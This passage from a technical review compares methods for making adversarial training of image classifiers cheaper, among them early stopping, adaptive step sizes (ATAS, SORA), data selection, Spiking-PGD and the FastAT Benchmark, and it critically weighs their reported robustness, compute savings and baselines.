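Yang and colleagues tested GAIR-AT on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer Wide ResNet. It scored 67.27% under PGD-20, almost ten points more than plain PGD training, but only 46.41% under AutoAttack, where plain training scored 53.98%. GAIR-AT's drop of 21 points between the two tests, compared with 3.5 for plain training, suggests gradient masking. The PGD scores of friendly training therefore need confirmation from AutoAttack, although this result is not direct evidence against early stopping, because GAIR-AT changes the weights of the images and keeps the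 full attack.

### Saved compute or a different trade-off

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) lists friendly training among methods for speeding up adversarial training, but the measured speed-ups are modest. Zhang and colleagues report fewer backward passes, but training time may not fall by the same proportion if images stay in the batch after their attacks stop. Sitawarin and colleagues describe P-SAT as only slightly faster than standard training.

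Part of the reason is P-SAT's schedule. If the attack runs in full from epoch 50 to epoch 100, the average is at least 6 passes per visit, even if the first half of training used no attack steps. So the saving in passes can't exceed 45%, and in practice it must be smaller.

The gain in clean accuracy is better documented, and it seems to come with a smaller loss of robustness than usual. TRADES has a setting, β, that controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In published results for the 34-layer Wide ResNet, lowering β from 6 to 1 raised clean accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced accuracy under PGD-20 by 7.5, a loss of about two points for each point gained. Early stopping with β = 6 raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and reduced PGD-20 accuracy by 0.6. Some of this advantage may come from comparing a small change with a large one, since a small reduction in β might also lose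 little robustness for each point of clean accuracy gained.

Shortening the attack for all images also trades robustness for clean accuracy. In the sweep by Gowal and colleagues, going from ten steps to four raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points, lowered robustness by 2.9 points under a much stronger test, and cut the passes per visit by 55%. Early stopping appears to lose less robustness but also to save less computation. The fairest comparison would be a fixed attack with the same average number of passes, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sitawarin and colleagues ran one. Without that comparison, the case for early stopping rests mainly on clean accuracy. The claim that it saves compute without losing robustness is best supported for P-SAT at 8/255, where the saving was small.

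## Setting the attack budget image by image

Early stopping and the FOSC threshold in dynamic adversarial training both give each image its own number of attack steps. The step size, the radius, whether the attack runs on an image at all, and how much of the network each step recomputes can also vary. Skipping some images or recomputing fewer layers reduces computation, just as taking fewer steps does. Changing the step size or the radius saves no computation by itself, because every step still takes a full gradient pass, but it can make a fixed number of steps more effective or make a one-step attack safe enough to replace a longer one.

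All of these methods need a signal for setting each image's attack budget. If the signal takes a lot of compute, it cancels out the compute the method saves, so most methods use something training already produces, such as the size of the gradient or the network's output scores.

### Smaller steps where the gradient is large

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) examined which images cause catastrophic overfitting. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM for 30 epochs, using a step of 10/255 that didn't cause a collapse, and recorded the average length of each image's gradient. They then sorted the images into ten groups by average gradient length and trained a new network with a step of 14/255, which did collapse. The loss surface became distorted first around images in the group with the largest gradients, where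 the loss peaked in the middle of the allowed range instead of at its edge.

They also trained separate networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest or largest gradients, for the same number of updates. None collapsed with a step of 10/255, but as the step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. The gradient sizes came from an earlier, stable run, so the collapse did not cause them. But they may partly reflect how hard the images are to classify, because the gradient of the cross-entropy grows both when the scores are sensitive to the image and when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

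The resulting method, adversarial training with adaptive step size (ATAS), keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient length and sets the step size α from it:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}}$$

On CIFAR-10, β is 0.5, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of 16/255, twice the radius. The step falls to 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and to 4/255 when √v is 0.03. The attack computes this gradient anyway, so ATAS still takes 2 passes per visit.

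A small step from a random point often can't reach the edge of the allowed range. ATAS therefore starts from each image's perturbation from the previous epoch, as the earlier single-step method ATTA does. ATTA is a natural control because it uses the same step size for every image. The accuracies below are percentages, with a perturbation radius of 8/255 on CIFAR and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Data and network | Clean, ATTA | Clean, ATAS | AutoAttack, ATTA | AutoAttack, ATAS | AutoAttack, PGD-10 training |
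|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.16 | 81.22 | 42.51 | 45.38 | 45.97 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.90 | 85.96 | 46.84 | 48.72 | 51.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.21 | 55.49 | 21.03 | 22.62 | 23.04 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.04 | 62.34 | 24.42 | 25.03 | 27.11 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66.62 | 69.10 | 45.00 | 46.01 | not run |

Adaptive steps improved robust accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points in every row. ATAS came within 0.6 points of PGD-10 training on the small network but was more than two points behind on the large one. Random-start FGSM with a fixed step fell to 0.00% on the large network for both CIFAR datasets.

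Some of the gain over ATTA could come from a different average step size rather than from varying the step between images. In a test with random starts, the adaptive steps averaged 10.8/255, compared with a fixed step of 8/255. Testing a fixed step equal to the adaptive average would separate the two effects. ATAS isn't sensitive to the overall scale of the step size. Changing γ/c from 12/255 to 20/255 moved ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.4 points.

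Huang and colleagues also argue from theory that ATAS converges faster. They bound how far training ends from the best achievable loss. The main term in the bound depends on the root mean square of the images' gradient limits with fixed steps, and on their ordinary mean with adaptive steps. The mean is never larger, and it is much smaller if a few images have huge gradients. However, the adaptive bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − β)^(1/4), which the paper inverts when comparing the two bounds. With β = 0.5 the factor is 1.19, so the adaptive bound is lower only if the root mean square exceeds the mean by more than 19%. The analysis also assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the image, which doesn't hold for deep networks.

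### A step size from the previous batch

ATAS uses the gradient's length as a rough guide to how far a single step can safely go. SORA, a method from 2026, estimates this from curvature instead. Let g be the gradient before the FGSM step and g′ the gradient at the finished adversarial image. As with FOSC, the weight update can supply g′ at no extra cost. If the loss is quadratic along the attack direction, and the step just taken had size α, the best step size would have been

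$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{\langle \text{sign}(g),\, g'\rangle}{\|g\|_1}$$

If the loss is linear, g′ equals g and r is 1, so there is no best step size and the method uses the largest step it allows. The value of r falls as the gradient turns further against the direction of the step.

In the two-pixel example, g is (1, 0.5), and its L1 norm is 1.5. After the full FGSM step, g′ is (−0.5, −1), so r is −1 and the formula gives a step of 0.5. This step size correctly prevents overshooting, since the loss along FGSM's direction is highest at (0.5, 0.5). But the loss there is only 0.375, against a maximum of 2, because FGSM's direction is wrong and changing the step size can't correct it.

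Retaking the step would need another pass, so SORA averages r over recent batches and applies the result to the next batch. Its step size therefore varies between batches but not between images. *SORA* justifies this by arguing that catastrophic overfitting affects all images at once. That doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who studied where the distortion begins, but it removes the reason for tracking each image separately. Not tracking each image also saves memory. ATAS has to store a perturbation for every training image, and a GPU that could run SORA on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images) didn't have enough memory for ATAS.

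SORA also replaces the numerator α with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at twice the radius. It then gives every colour value of every pixel a random step between zero and the chosen size. The random steps address what *SORA* calls epsilon overfitting, in which a collapsed network resists FGSM at some step lengths but not at others. One such network remained accurate at 6/255 but failed at 2/255. SORA also omits the projection into the radius, so a pixel can end up as much as three radii from its original value.

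On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adaptive part of SORA has very little effect. At a radius of 8/255, the step is capped unless the average r falls below about 0.68, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed at the cap throughout training except in a few early batches. The results there come mostly from large random steps. The following table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10, for 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 at four radii, each tested at its training radius. N-FGSM is the single-step method with extra noise.

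| Radius | ATAS (%) | N-FGSM (%) | SORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.40 / 66.44 | 87.85 / 66.86 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 79.90 / 48.64 |
| 12/255 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 72.18 / 37.32 |
| 16/255 | 83.89 / 8.86 | 61.20 / 29.23 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

SORA and N-FGSM are equally robust up to 12/255, within the spread between runs. At 16/255, SORA's robust accuracy is two points lower than N-FGSM's, but its clean accuracy is six and a half points higher. On Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet-28, SORA again has lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack (14.31% against 16.58%) and higher clean accuracy. These cases don't fit the claim in *SORA* that the method consistently matches or surpasses the best fast methods.

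The ATAS column conflicts with the original results. Huang and colleagues reported 30.56% at 12/255 and 21.09% at 16/255 for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, which should give lower figures than PGD-10. At 8/255, the rerun had six points more clean accuracy than the original, which suggests that the rerun's training attacks were too weak, possibly because c is on the same scale as the gradient. Rescaling the images or averaging the loss differently would change every step size, even with the recommended settings.

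Curvature matters more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, where SORA kept adjusting its step. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.90%. Removing the adaptive step lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random steps hardly changed it. However, SORA's developers chose its adaptive settings on PathMNIST, while N-FGSM used settings from other datasets. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%. Ordinary PGD-2 beat both methods under AutoAttack with 40.84% accuracy, but it used one more pass per visit.

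A line search finds a step size more directly by trying several. FGSM-CKPT, a 2020 method, divides the FGSM step into equal fractions, runs the network at each one, and trains on the fraction with the lowest accuracy. In the two-pixel example, the losses at successive quarters of the step are 0.28, 0.375, 0.28 and 0, so the search picks the half-step, as SORA's formula does. The extra points need only forward runs, but these still lengthen training. In tests by Huang and colleagues, who call the method SSAT, it took twice as long as ATAS to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It scored 37.06% under AutoAttack, and on CIFAR-100 it collapsed to 1.09%.

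### A radius for each image

Instance-adaptive and customized adversarial training, from 2019 and 2020, change the radius itself for each image. The reasoning is that some images lie so close to another class that the network can't defend them at the full radius, and trying to do so reduces clean accuracy. A simple rule starts with a small radius, raises it when the attack fails, and lowers it when the attack succeeds. The number of passes stays the same if the rule reuses the result of the ordinary training attack.

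The rule needs a reliable attack because it treats a failed attack as evidence that the image is safe. Suppose the network misclassifies the two-pixel image once the loss reaches 0.8. The worst-case perturbation first reaches that loss at a radius of about 0.58, so the radius should settle there. But an attack with two steps of half the radius doesn't succeed until the radius is 0.8. The loss along FGSM's direction never exceeds 0.375, so FGSM always fails, and the rule would raise the radius to its limit and record the image as fully defended. The same error would occur on real images if the network had undergone catastrophic overfitting.

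Testing uses the same radius for every image. Training on an image at a radius of 3/255 may help the network label it correctly when it isn't attacked, but gives the network little training against attacks on it at a test radius of 8/255. Per-image radii therefore trade some robustness at the test radius for clean accuracy, unless defending the hardest images was making the network worse on the others.

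### Learning how to attack each image

In *A²*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) train a small model to choose the attack instead of choosing one signal by hand. For each of the K attack steps, the model selects one of seven moves: a step along the gradient or its sign, either of these with momentum, one of two kinds of random noise, or no move. With ten steps, there are about 282 million possible sequences. The model also picks a step size, as a weighted average of five sizes from a chosen maximum η down to η/10,000.

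The model makes these choices using attention, which scores each option by how well it matches a query. The query is a projection of the image's current gradient, and the model compares it with a learned vector for each move and each step size. A higher score makes a move more likely to be selected and gives a step size more weight in the average. After each weight update, the attacker's own parameters change in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

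Xu and colleagues first tested the attacker on already trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table shows percent accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The learned attacks used an η of 8/255, while PGD used steps of 2/255.

| Defence | PGD-10 | A², 10 steps | PGD-20 | A², 20 steps | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 54.78 | 53.65 | 53.76 | 53.24 | 53.28 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 60.22 | 59.60 | 59.64 | 59.34 | 59.49 |
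| MART with weight perturbation | 60.38 | 59.51 | 59.52 | 59.25 | 59.29 |

Ten learned steps were about as strong as 20 PGD steps, and 20 learned steps were slightly stronger than 100 PGD steps. With η set to 2/255, the same as PGD's step size, 20 learned steps beat PGD-100 on only one of the three networks. Much of the advantage may therefore come from taking large steps first and small ones later, which a fixed schedule could do without a learned model. A PGD baseline with shrinking steps would show how much adapting the steps to each image adds.

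Xu and colleagues point out that "no move" lets the attack stop early, but this saves no computation in their algorithm, because it computes a new gradient at every step, whatever move follows. The method makes a K-step attack stronger without reducing the number of steps.

### Attacking a quarter of the images

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye and colleagues (not the group that developed Amata) attack only 25% of the images in each batch, using the full ten PGD steps. The loss has two parts, an average over the attacked images and an average over the clean versions of all images in the batch.

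Their first rule selects images by margin, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. An image's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{|\text{margin}| + \epsilon}$$

where ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image with a margin of 0.5 is about eight times as likely to be drawn as one with a margin of 4. Their second rule computes each image's gradient with respect to the weights and compares its direction with the batch average. The closer the match, the higher the chance of selection, and images whose gradients point against the average have none. In the first two epochs, when scores are unreliable, both rules select at random.

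An image's distance from the boundary is roughly its margin divided by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, which measures how quickly the margin can shrink. An image with a margin of 4 and a norm of 200 is about 5/255 from the boundary, well within the usual radius. An image with a margin of 1 and a norm of 20 is about 13/255 away, outside the radius, yet the rule gives it priority.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) |
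|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| PGD-10 on all images | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| PGD-10 on a random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| PGD-10 on a quarter, by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| PGD-10 on a quarter, by gradient match | 73.48 | 32.19 |

Margin selection beat both the random quarter and training on every image. The figures look doubtful, however, so this is weaker support for the margin as a signal than it would otherwise be. A ResNet-18 with standard training normally has no accuracy left under a working PGD attack at 8/255, and it scored 0.00% under PGD-10 in *SORA*'s tests. Here, it kept 11.55% under a 40-step attack, so the attack was probably too weak. The 38.02% for training on every image is low, since ResNet-18 reached 48.94% under PGD-50 in Huang and colleagues' tests. Ye and colleagues also name AutoAttack in their setup but give results only for PGD-40.

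The random quarter is the right control, but its clean accuracy was eight points lower than margin selection's, even though both attacked the same number of images. Attacking images that are mostly far from the boundary shouldn't reduce accuracy that much, so this run may have trained badly. On MNIST, where all the runs looked normal, the random quarter scored 88.98% under PGD-40, compared with 91.25% for margin selection and 91.14% for full training.

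The method should need 66% fewer passes. Ten attack steps on a quarter of the images average 2.5 passes per image, and the weight update adds 1 for the clean images and 0.25 for the attacked ones. The total is 3.75, compared with 11 when every image is attacked. Measured training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, though Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. Gradient matching adds computation because it needs a separate weight gradient for every image, while an ordinary backward pass returns only the batch's total.

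### Recomputing part of the network

An attack step changes the image only a little, so many of the values inside the network barely change either. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, use this to make each step cheaper instead of removing steps. Their method, Spiking-PGD, measures how much a layer's input a has changed since the last attack step:

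$$\frac{\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|}$$

If the change is below a threshold ρ, the layer reuses its previous output. Otherwise, it computes a new one. Software that calculates gradients automatically treats a reused output as a constant, which would block the gradient from reaching the image. Spiking-PGD avoids this by multiplying the incoming gradient by the layer's weights, as if the layer had run normally. Without this substitute gradient, the attack was much weaker at low budgets.

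On finished CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, Spiking-PGD was stronger than PGD with fewer steps at the same estimated cost, especially when the budget was small. For adversarial training, Hou and colleagues start with a threshold of 0.1 and lower it to zero over 200 epochs:

$$\rho(t) = 0.1 \cdot \frac{e^{-\lambda t/200} - e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

With λ = 2, the threshold falls from about 0.055 at epoch 50 to about 0.027 at epoch 100, so attacks become more exact as training proceeds, as they do when a schedule adds steps. At this setting, training nearly matched the best clean and robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, using less than 30% of the computation.

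Training was less smooth than this result suggests. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 and recovered only as the threshold fell. The reuse rule is a likely cause. If the first layer reuses its output, the second layer's input hasn't changed, so it reuses its output too, and so on through the network. The gradient then stays the same, and the attack takes another step in the same direction. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the first four layers changed by only 1% to 7% after the first attack step, below the starting threshold of 10%. Early in training, Spiking-PGD may therefore compute one gradient and reuse it, which would make the attack close to FGSM. Robust accuracy later recovered, so this needn't do lasting harm, but the risk is the same as with any FGSM start.

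Hou and colleagues' 30% figure is the share of full-precision operations that the attack carries out, not a share of training time. A reused layer skips its forward computation but still multiplies by its weights in the backward pass. If the forward and backward passes took equal computation and only the forward share fell to 30%, the attack would still do 65% of its original computation. The weight update still needs a full pass.

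### Two images that test the signals

These methods assume that a signal that takes little compute can identify the images on which a larger attack budget would help most. Two difficult cases show what the signals measure. The first is a photograph of a dog labelled as a cat. A well-trained network classifies it as a dog with high confidence, so the image counts as badly misclassified even without an attack. The second is a correctly labelled image so close to another class that some attack within the radius will succeed however long training lasts.

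| Signal and method | Mislabelled image | Image that can't be defended |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed, early stopping | No attack, if τ is 0 | One or a few steps |
| Steps needed, geometry-aware reweighting | Almost the highest weight | Almost the highest weight |
| Gradient length, ATAS | Small step | Usually a small step |
| Size of the margin, selection | Rare attacks | Very frequent attacks |
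| Success of the last attack, per-image radius | Radius shrinks to zero | Radius shrinks to a level the network can defend |

Giving a mislabelled image a larger attack budget is harmful because it makes the network learn the wrong label over a larger region. Most of the methods avoid this, though sometimes by accident. Margin selection avoids it because it ignores the sign of the margin. An image with a margin of −8 has the same low chance of being selected as one with a margin of +8, although the network fails on the first and is secure on the second. For the same reason, margin selection would also rarely select a correctly labelled image that the network has not yet learned.

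Gradient matching can exclude a mislabelled image or favour it, depending on how well the network fits the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch has four images whose weight gradients all lie along one line. Early in training, three correctly labelled images might each have a gradient of +1 and the mislabelled one −1. The average is +0.5, so the rule cannot select the mislabelled image. Later, the network fits the other three well and their gradients shrink to +0.1, while the mislabelled image's stays at −1. The average is now −0.175, and the rule can select only the mislabelled image. Real gradients have millions of dimensions and batches are larger, which weakens the effect, but an image with a persistently large gradient still pulls the average towards its own gradient.

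The problem is clearest in geometry-aware reweighting, which gives images that need few steps more weight in the update. With a ten-step attack, an image that needs no steps or one step gets a weight above 0.999, so both awkward images count almost fully in every epoch. Label errors are a practical concern, and the SORA paper leaves the house-number dataset SVHN out of its tests because of them.

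A single measurement of margin or step count can't distinguish an image that can't be defended from one that the network will learn to defend within a few epochs, because both have small margins and take few steps to fool. If the margin of the image that can't be defended stays at 0.1, margin selection will remain about 40 times as likely to draw it as an image with a margin of 4. A record over several epochs could distinguish the two, since the margin or the number of steps would rise only for the image that the network learns to defend. ATAS already stores a running average for each image, but uses it to smooth the step size, not to look for a trend.

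The signals also lead to opposite policies. Early stopping, ATAS and per-image radii weaken the attack on vulnerable images, while margin selection and geometry-aware reweighting concentrate training on them. So far, the weaker attacks have held up better under strong tests. ATAS kept its advantage over fixed steps under AutoAttack on all three datasets. Geometry-aware reweighting had high PGD scores but fell behind plain PGD training under AutoAttack, and margin selection has only PGD results. The methods differ in too many other ways for these results to show which policy is better. A more direct test would be to swap the labels on a known share of the training images and record how much of the attack budget each rule gives them.

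## Robustness kept per unit of compute

The methods so far ran on different networks, with different losses, training lengths and test attacks, so their accuracies can't go into a single ranking. Two ratios make them easier to compare:

$$\text{retained robustness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy of the method}}{\text{robust accuracy of full training}}, \qquad \text{relative cost} = \frac{\text{training time of the method}}{\text{training time of full training}}$$

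Full training means multi-step adversarial training in the same setup, evaluated with the same test attack. In the ResNet-18 runs by Jia and colleagues, for example, PGD-2 training kept 91% of PGD-10's AutoAttack accuracy while using 29% of the compute.

### How the ratios depend on the setup

The result depends a little on the test attack. The same PGD-2 network retained 89% under PGD-50 and 93% under the C&W attack. The difference can be much larger if a network masks its gradients.

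The test radius matters more. In the MNIST experiments by Johnson and Rim, the network trained with PGD-3 kept 99.5% of the accuracy of the one trained with PGD-40 at the training radius and 95% at twice that radius. It kept only 80% when the test attack could instead change each pixel by up to 0.15. Training with PGD-3 took about 12% as much compute as training with PGD-40.

An unstable method's result can depend heavily on which checkpoint is evaluated. In the runs by Jia and colleagues, the robustness retained by random-start FGSM was 76% at its best checkpoint and zero at its last.

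Both ratios depend on which PGD-10 run is the baseline. Jia and colleagues also trained with PGD-10 on a short cyclic schedule, which took 71 minutes instead of 265. PGD-2 on the long schedule retained 95% of that shorter run's robustness but took 8% longer, whereas it took 71% less time than the 265-minute PGD-10 run.

Retained robustness is also not very informative at a radius so small that an undefended network stays accurate under attack. At a relative radius of 0.020, Johnson and Rim's undefended network had 99.6% of the accuracy of PGD-40. A more informative measure there is the share of PGD-40's improvement over the undefended network that a method keeps. At the training radius, PGD-3 kept 94% of that improvement.

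Dividing retained robustness by relative compute nearly always favours the fastest method. Random-start FGSM would score 4.0 at its best checkpoint, PGD-2 3.1 and PGD-10 1.0, although the FGSM run later collapsed. The extra time needed for each further point of accuracy is a better measure of efficiency. Going from PGD-2 to PGD-10 took 188 more minutes and added 4.2 points, or about 45 minutes per point.

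### Why passes are not seconds

Counting gradient passes assumes that a weight update takes as long as one attack step. In practice, each update also involves loading images, changing the weights and other work that doesn't depend on the attack. A simple model of the time per epoch is

$$T(K) = a + bK$$

where b is the time for one attack step over the whole training set and a is the time for everything else. The pass count is the special case in which a equals b.

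In Johnson and Rim's MNIST runs, the fixed time a was 5.4 seconds and the time per attack step b was 2.65 seconds, so the fixed part took about as long as two attack steps. Their measured times were 7.8 seconds for one step, 10.6 for two, 32.3 for ten and 110.5 for 40. PGD-2 therefore took 33% as long as PGD-10, compared with the 27% predicted by the pass count. A single step took 24% as long as PGD-10, compared with a predicted 18%. Fixed time affects the shortest attacks most because it makes up a larger share of their total.

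On a larger network, the steps account for most of the attack time. Xu and colleagues timed the attack alone on a 34-layer Wide ResNet, at 19.75 seconds for one step, 147.09 for ten and 287.76 for 20. Each extra step added about 14 seconds, on top of a fixed five to six seconds. Their learned attack took 157.61 seconds for ten steps and 302.51 for 20, which is 7% and 5% longer than PGD. Ten learned steps were about as strong as 20 PGD steps on trained networks, so an evaluator could get similar strength in 55% of the time. In training with the same number of steps, however, the learned attack adds time rather than saving it, and an epoch rose from 920 seconds to 970.

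The small-radius training on CelebA in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* is at the other extreme. With three to five steps, it took 69% of the time of ten-step training, although the pass count predicts 36% to 55%. If the linear model holds and the two methods differ only in their steps, the fixed part of the training time was as long as 6 to 13 attack steps. Removing the attack would then leave 38% to 56% of the ten-step training time. The paper calls the step count the practical bottleneck, but these timings suggest that something other than the attack took at least as long as a five-step attack.

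### Batches that wait for their slowest image

Passes and seconds can differ even more when each image gets its own number of steps. Suppose half the images in a batch need two attack steps, a quarter need five and a quarter need ten. The mean is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4.75$$

Including the weight update, this comes to 5.75 passes per image, a little over half of PGD-10's 11. But a graphics processor works on the whole batch at once, so if finished images stay in the batch, the loop runs ten rounds on every image and takes as long as PGD-10.

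Removing finished images saves time, but less than the mean suggests. A batch of 128 would shrink to 64 images after the second round and 32 after the fifth. A round with 32 images usually takes more than a quarter as long as one with 128, because starting each operation takes some time and a small batch may not keep the processor busy. If a fifth of the time for a full round is fixed and the rest is proportional to the number of images, the ten rounds take as long as 5.8 full ones, and the relative compute time is 62% instead of 52%. Removing images can also change the attack if batch normalization uses averages over the current batch, because those averages shift when images leave.

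A schedule that gives every image in an epoch the same number of steps avoids this problem. Amata's saving in time matched its saving in passes, whereas the FOSC method, which stops images individually, took longer than PGD-10.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao (2026) made the broadest comparison under one setup in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplementing more than 20 methods, most of them single-step, in shared code. They trained each method for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny ImageNet. They kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on images held out from the training set. They don't state the perturbation radius, but the accuracies fit the usual 8/255.

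The table shows selected results. LIET removes label information during training, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from stored gradient information. "Retained" compares each method's AutoAttack accuracy with that of multi-step PGD training with weight averaging, where the tested model uses a running average of the weights from training.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 (%) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 (%) | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Retained, CIFAR-10 | Retained, CIFAR-100 | Retained, Tiny ImageNet |
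|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 99% | 54% | 52% |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 99% | 99% | 101% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 49.89 | 2,647 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| GAT | 85.10 | 49.15 | 2,876 | 97% | 82% | 57% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 48.64 | 1,824 | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 95% | 92% | 95% |
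| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| PGD without averaging | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 | 88% | 80% | 86% |

On CIFAR-10, LIET retains 99% of averaged PGD's robustness in 37% of the training time, and N-FGSM retains 95% in 28%. Going from N-FGSM to LIET takes about 300 more seconds per point of AutoAttack accuracy, while going from LIET to averaged PGD takes about 8,800 per point and adds only half a point.

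LIET is 1.6 points ahead of averaged PGD under PGD-10 but half a point behind under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET, so a rerun by another group would be useful, and the shared code and published settings make one fairly easy.

LIET and FGSM-PGI rank broadly the same across datasets, but NuAT falls from second place on CIFAR-10 to last on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's claim of a broadly stable ranking therefore does not hold for NuAT. A method chosen on CIFAR-10 alone could lose nearly half its retained robustness on a harder dataset.

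Pan and Yao don't state how many attack steps their PGD baseline uses. If training time were proportional to the number of passes, the 1,902 seconds for random-start FGSM would imply about six steps for PGD. If the fixed overhead took as long as 2.4 attack steps, slightly more than in Johnson and Rim's runs, the same timings would fit ten. The difference in robustness is probably small, since Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.75 points by going from eight steps to ten. But a gain of that size in the baseline would lower LIET's retained robustness to about 98%.

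Pan and Yao say that every method uses weight averaging and label smoothing, which softens the training labels, yet they list PGD with and without averaging as separate baselines. Plain PGD is probably the exception. The *FastAT Benchmark* homepage describes a shared settings file and a further file for each method, which would make such an exception easy. If so, the averaged run is the fair baseline, because the single-step methods also use averaging. Against the plain run, N-FGSM would retain 108% of its robustness and LIET 113%, mostly because they use averaging and plain PGD does not.

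Another reason to doubt the plain run as a baseline is that its clean and robust accuracies are close to those of PGD-2 and PGD-4 in the tests by Jia and colleagues, whose PGD-10 network reached 48.68% without averaging. A gain of six points from averaging also seems large when both runs keep their best checkpoint. Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Their results support the claim that these methods can match it, but the claim that they can surpass it depends on the plain run, or on LIET's lead of 0.11 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is smaller than the spread between seeds.

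### The middle methods side by side

The benchmark includes "free" training but no fixed two-step, curriculum or early-stopped method, so the next table collects figures for those from separate experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Rows with different letters come from different setups, so their accuracies and times are not comparable. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Setup | Training | Passes per visit | Relative time | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Retained |
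|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 11 | 100% | 82.32 | 48.68 | 100% |
| A | PGD-4 | 5 | 45% | 86.15 | 45.11 | 93% |
| A | PGD-2 | 3 | 29% | 86.28 | 44.47 | 91% |
| B, ResNet-18 | Ten steps, TRADES with weight perturbation | about 14, from time | 100% | 80.41 | 49.67 | 100% |
| B | ACAT, two steps | about 6, from time | 42% | 82.41 | 49.80 | 100% |
| C, Wide ResNet | PGD-10 | 11 | 100% | 86.18 | 49.72 | 100% |
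| C | P-SAT, early stopping | 6 to 11 | slightly below 100% | 86.84 | 50.75 | 102% |
| D, ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 11 | 100% | — | 45.97 | 100% |
| D | ATAS, adaptive step size | 2 | — | 81.22 | 45.38 | 99% |
| E, ResNet-18 | Amata, rising step count | 7 | 62% | — | — | — |
| E | Dynamic, FOSC threshold | up to 11 | 113% | — | — | — |
| F, Wide ResNet | Delayed, clean images first | 5.5 | 53% | — | — | — |
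| G, Wide ResNet | Friendly adversarial training | below 11 | — | 89.34 | — | — |
| H, ResNet-50 | Curriculum with batch mixing | about 2.75, if lessons are equally long | — | 88.49 | — | — |
| I, 18-layer network | M-DEAT, repeats added by gradient | — | 63% of PGD-7 | 84.57 | — | — |
| J, ResNet-18 | Attack on a quarter, by margin | 3.75 | 78% | 79.32 | — | — |

Setup A comes from Jia and colleagues, B from Addepalli and colleagues, C from Sitawarin and colleagues, and D from Huang and colleagues. The others come from the experiments that introduced each method, except that the time for the FOSC method comes from the Amata experiments.

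Among the scheduled methods, Amata and delayed training have the clearest time savings, but their robustness was measured with PGD. P-SAT did well under AutoAttack but saved almost no time. Of the middle methods in the table, only PGD-2, PGD-4 and ACAT have a measured relative time and an AutoAttack result from the same experiment. ACAT has the best combination, retaining all the robustness of its ten-step counterpart in 42% of the time. That counterpart is slower than plain PGD-10, however, and ACAT takes 52% of PGD-10's time in the same setup.

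### Does single-step training make the middle unnecessary?

The table gives some evidence that it does. PGD-2 retained 91% of the robustness in setup A, while N-FGSM retained 95% in the benchmark with about the same relative compute. Jia and colleagues' learned starting point is a better comparison with PGD-2 because it was also tested in setup A. It retained 99.6% in 31% of the training time.

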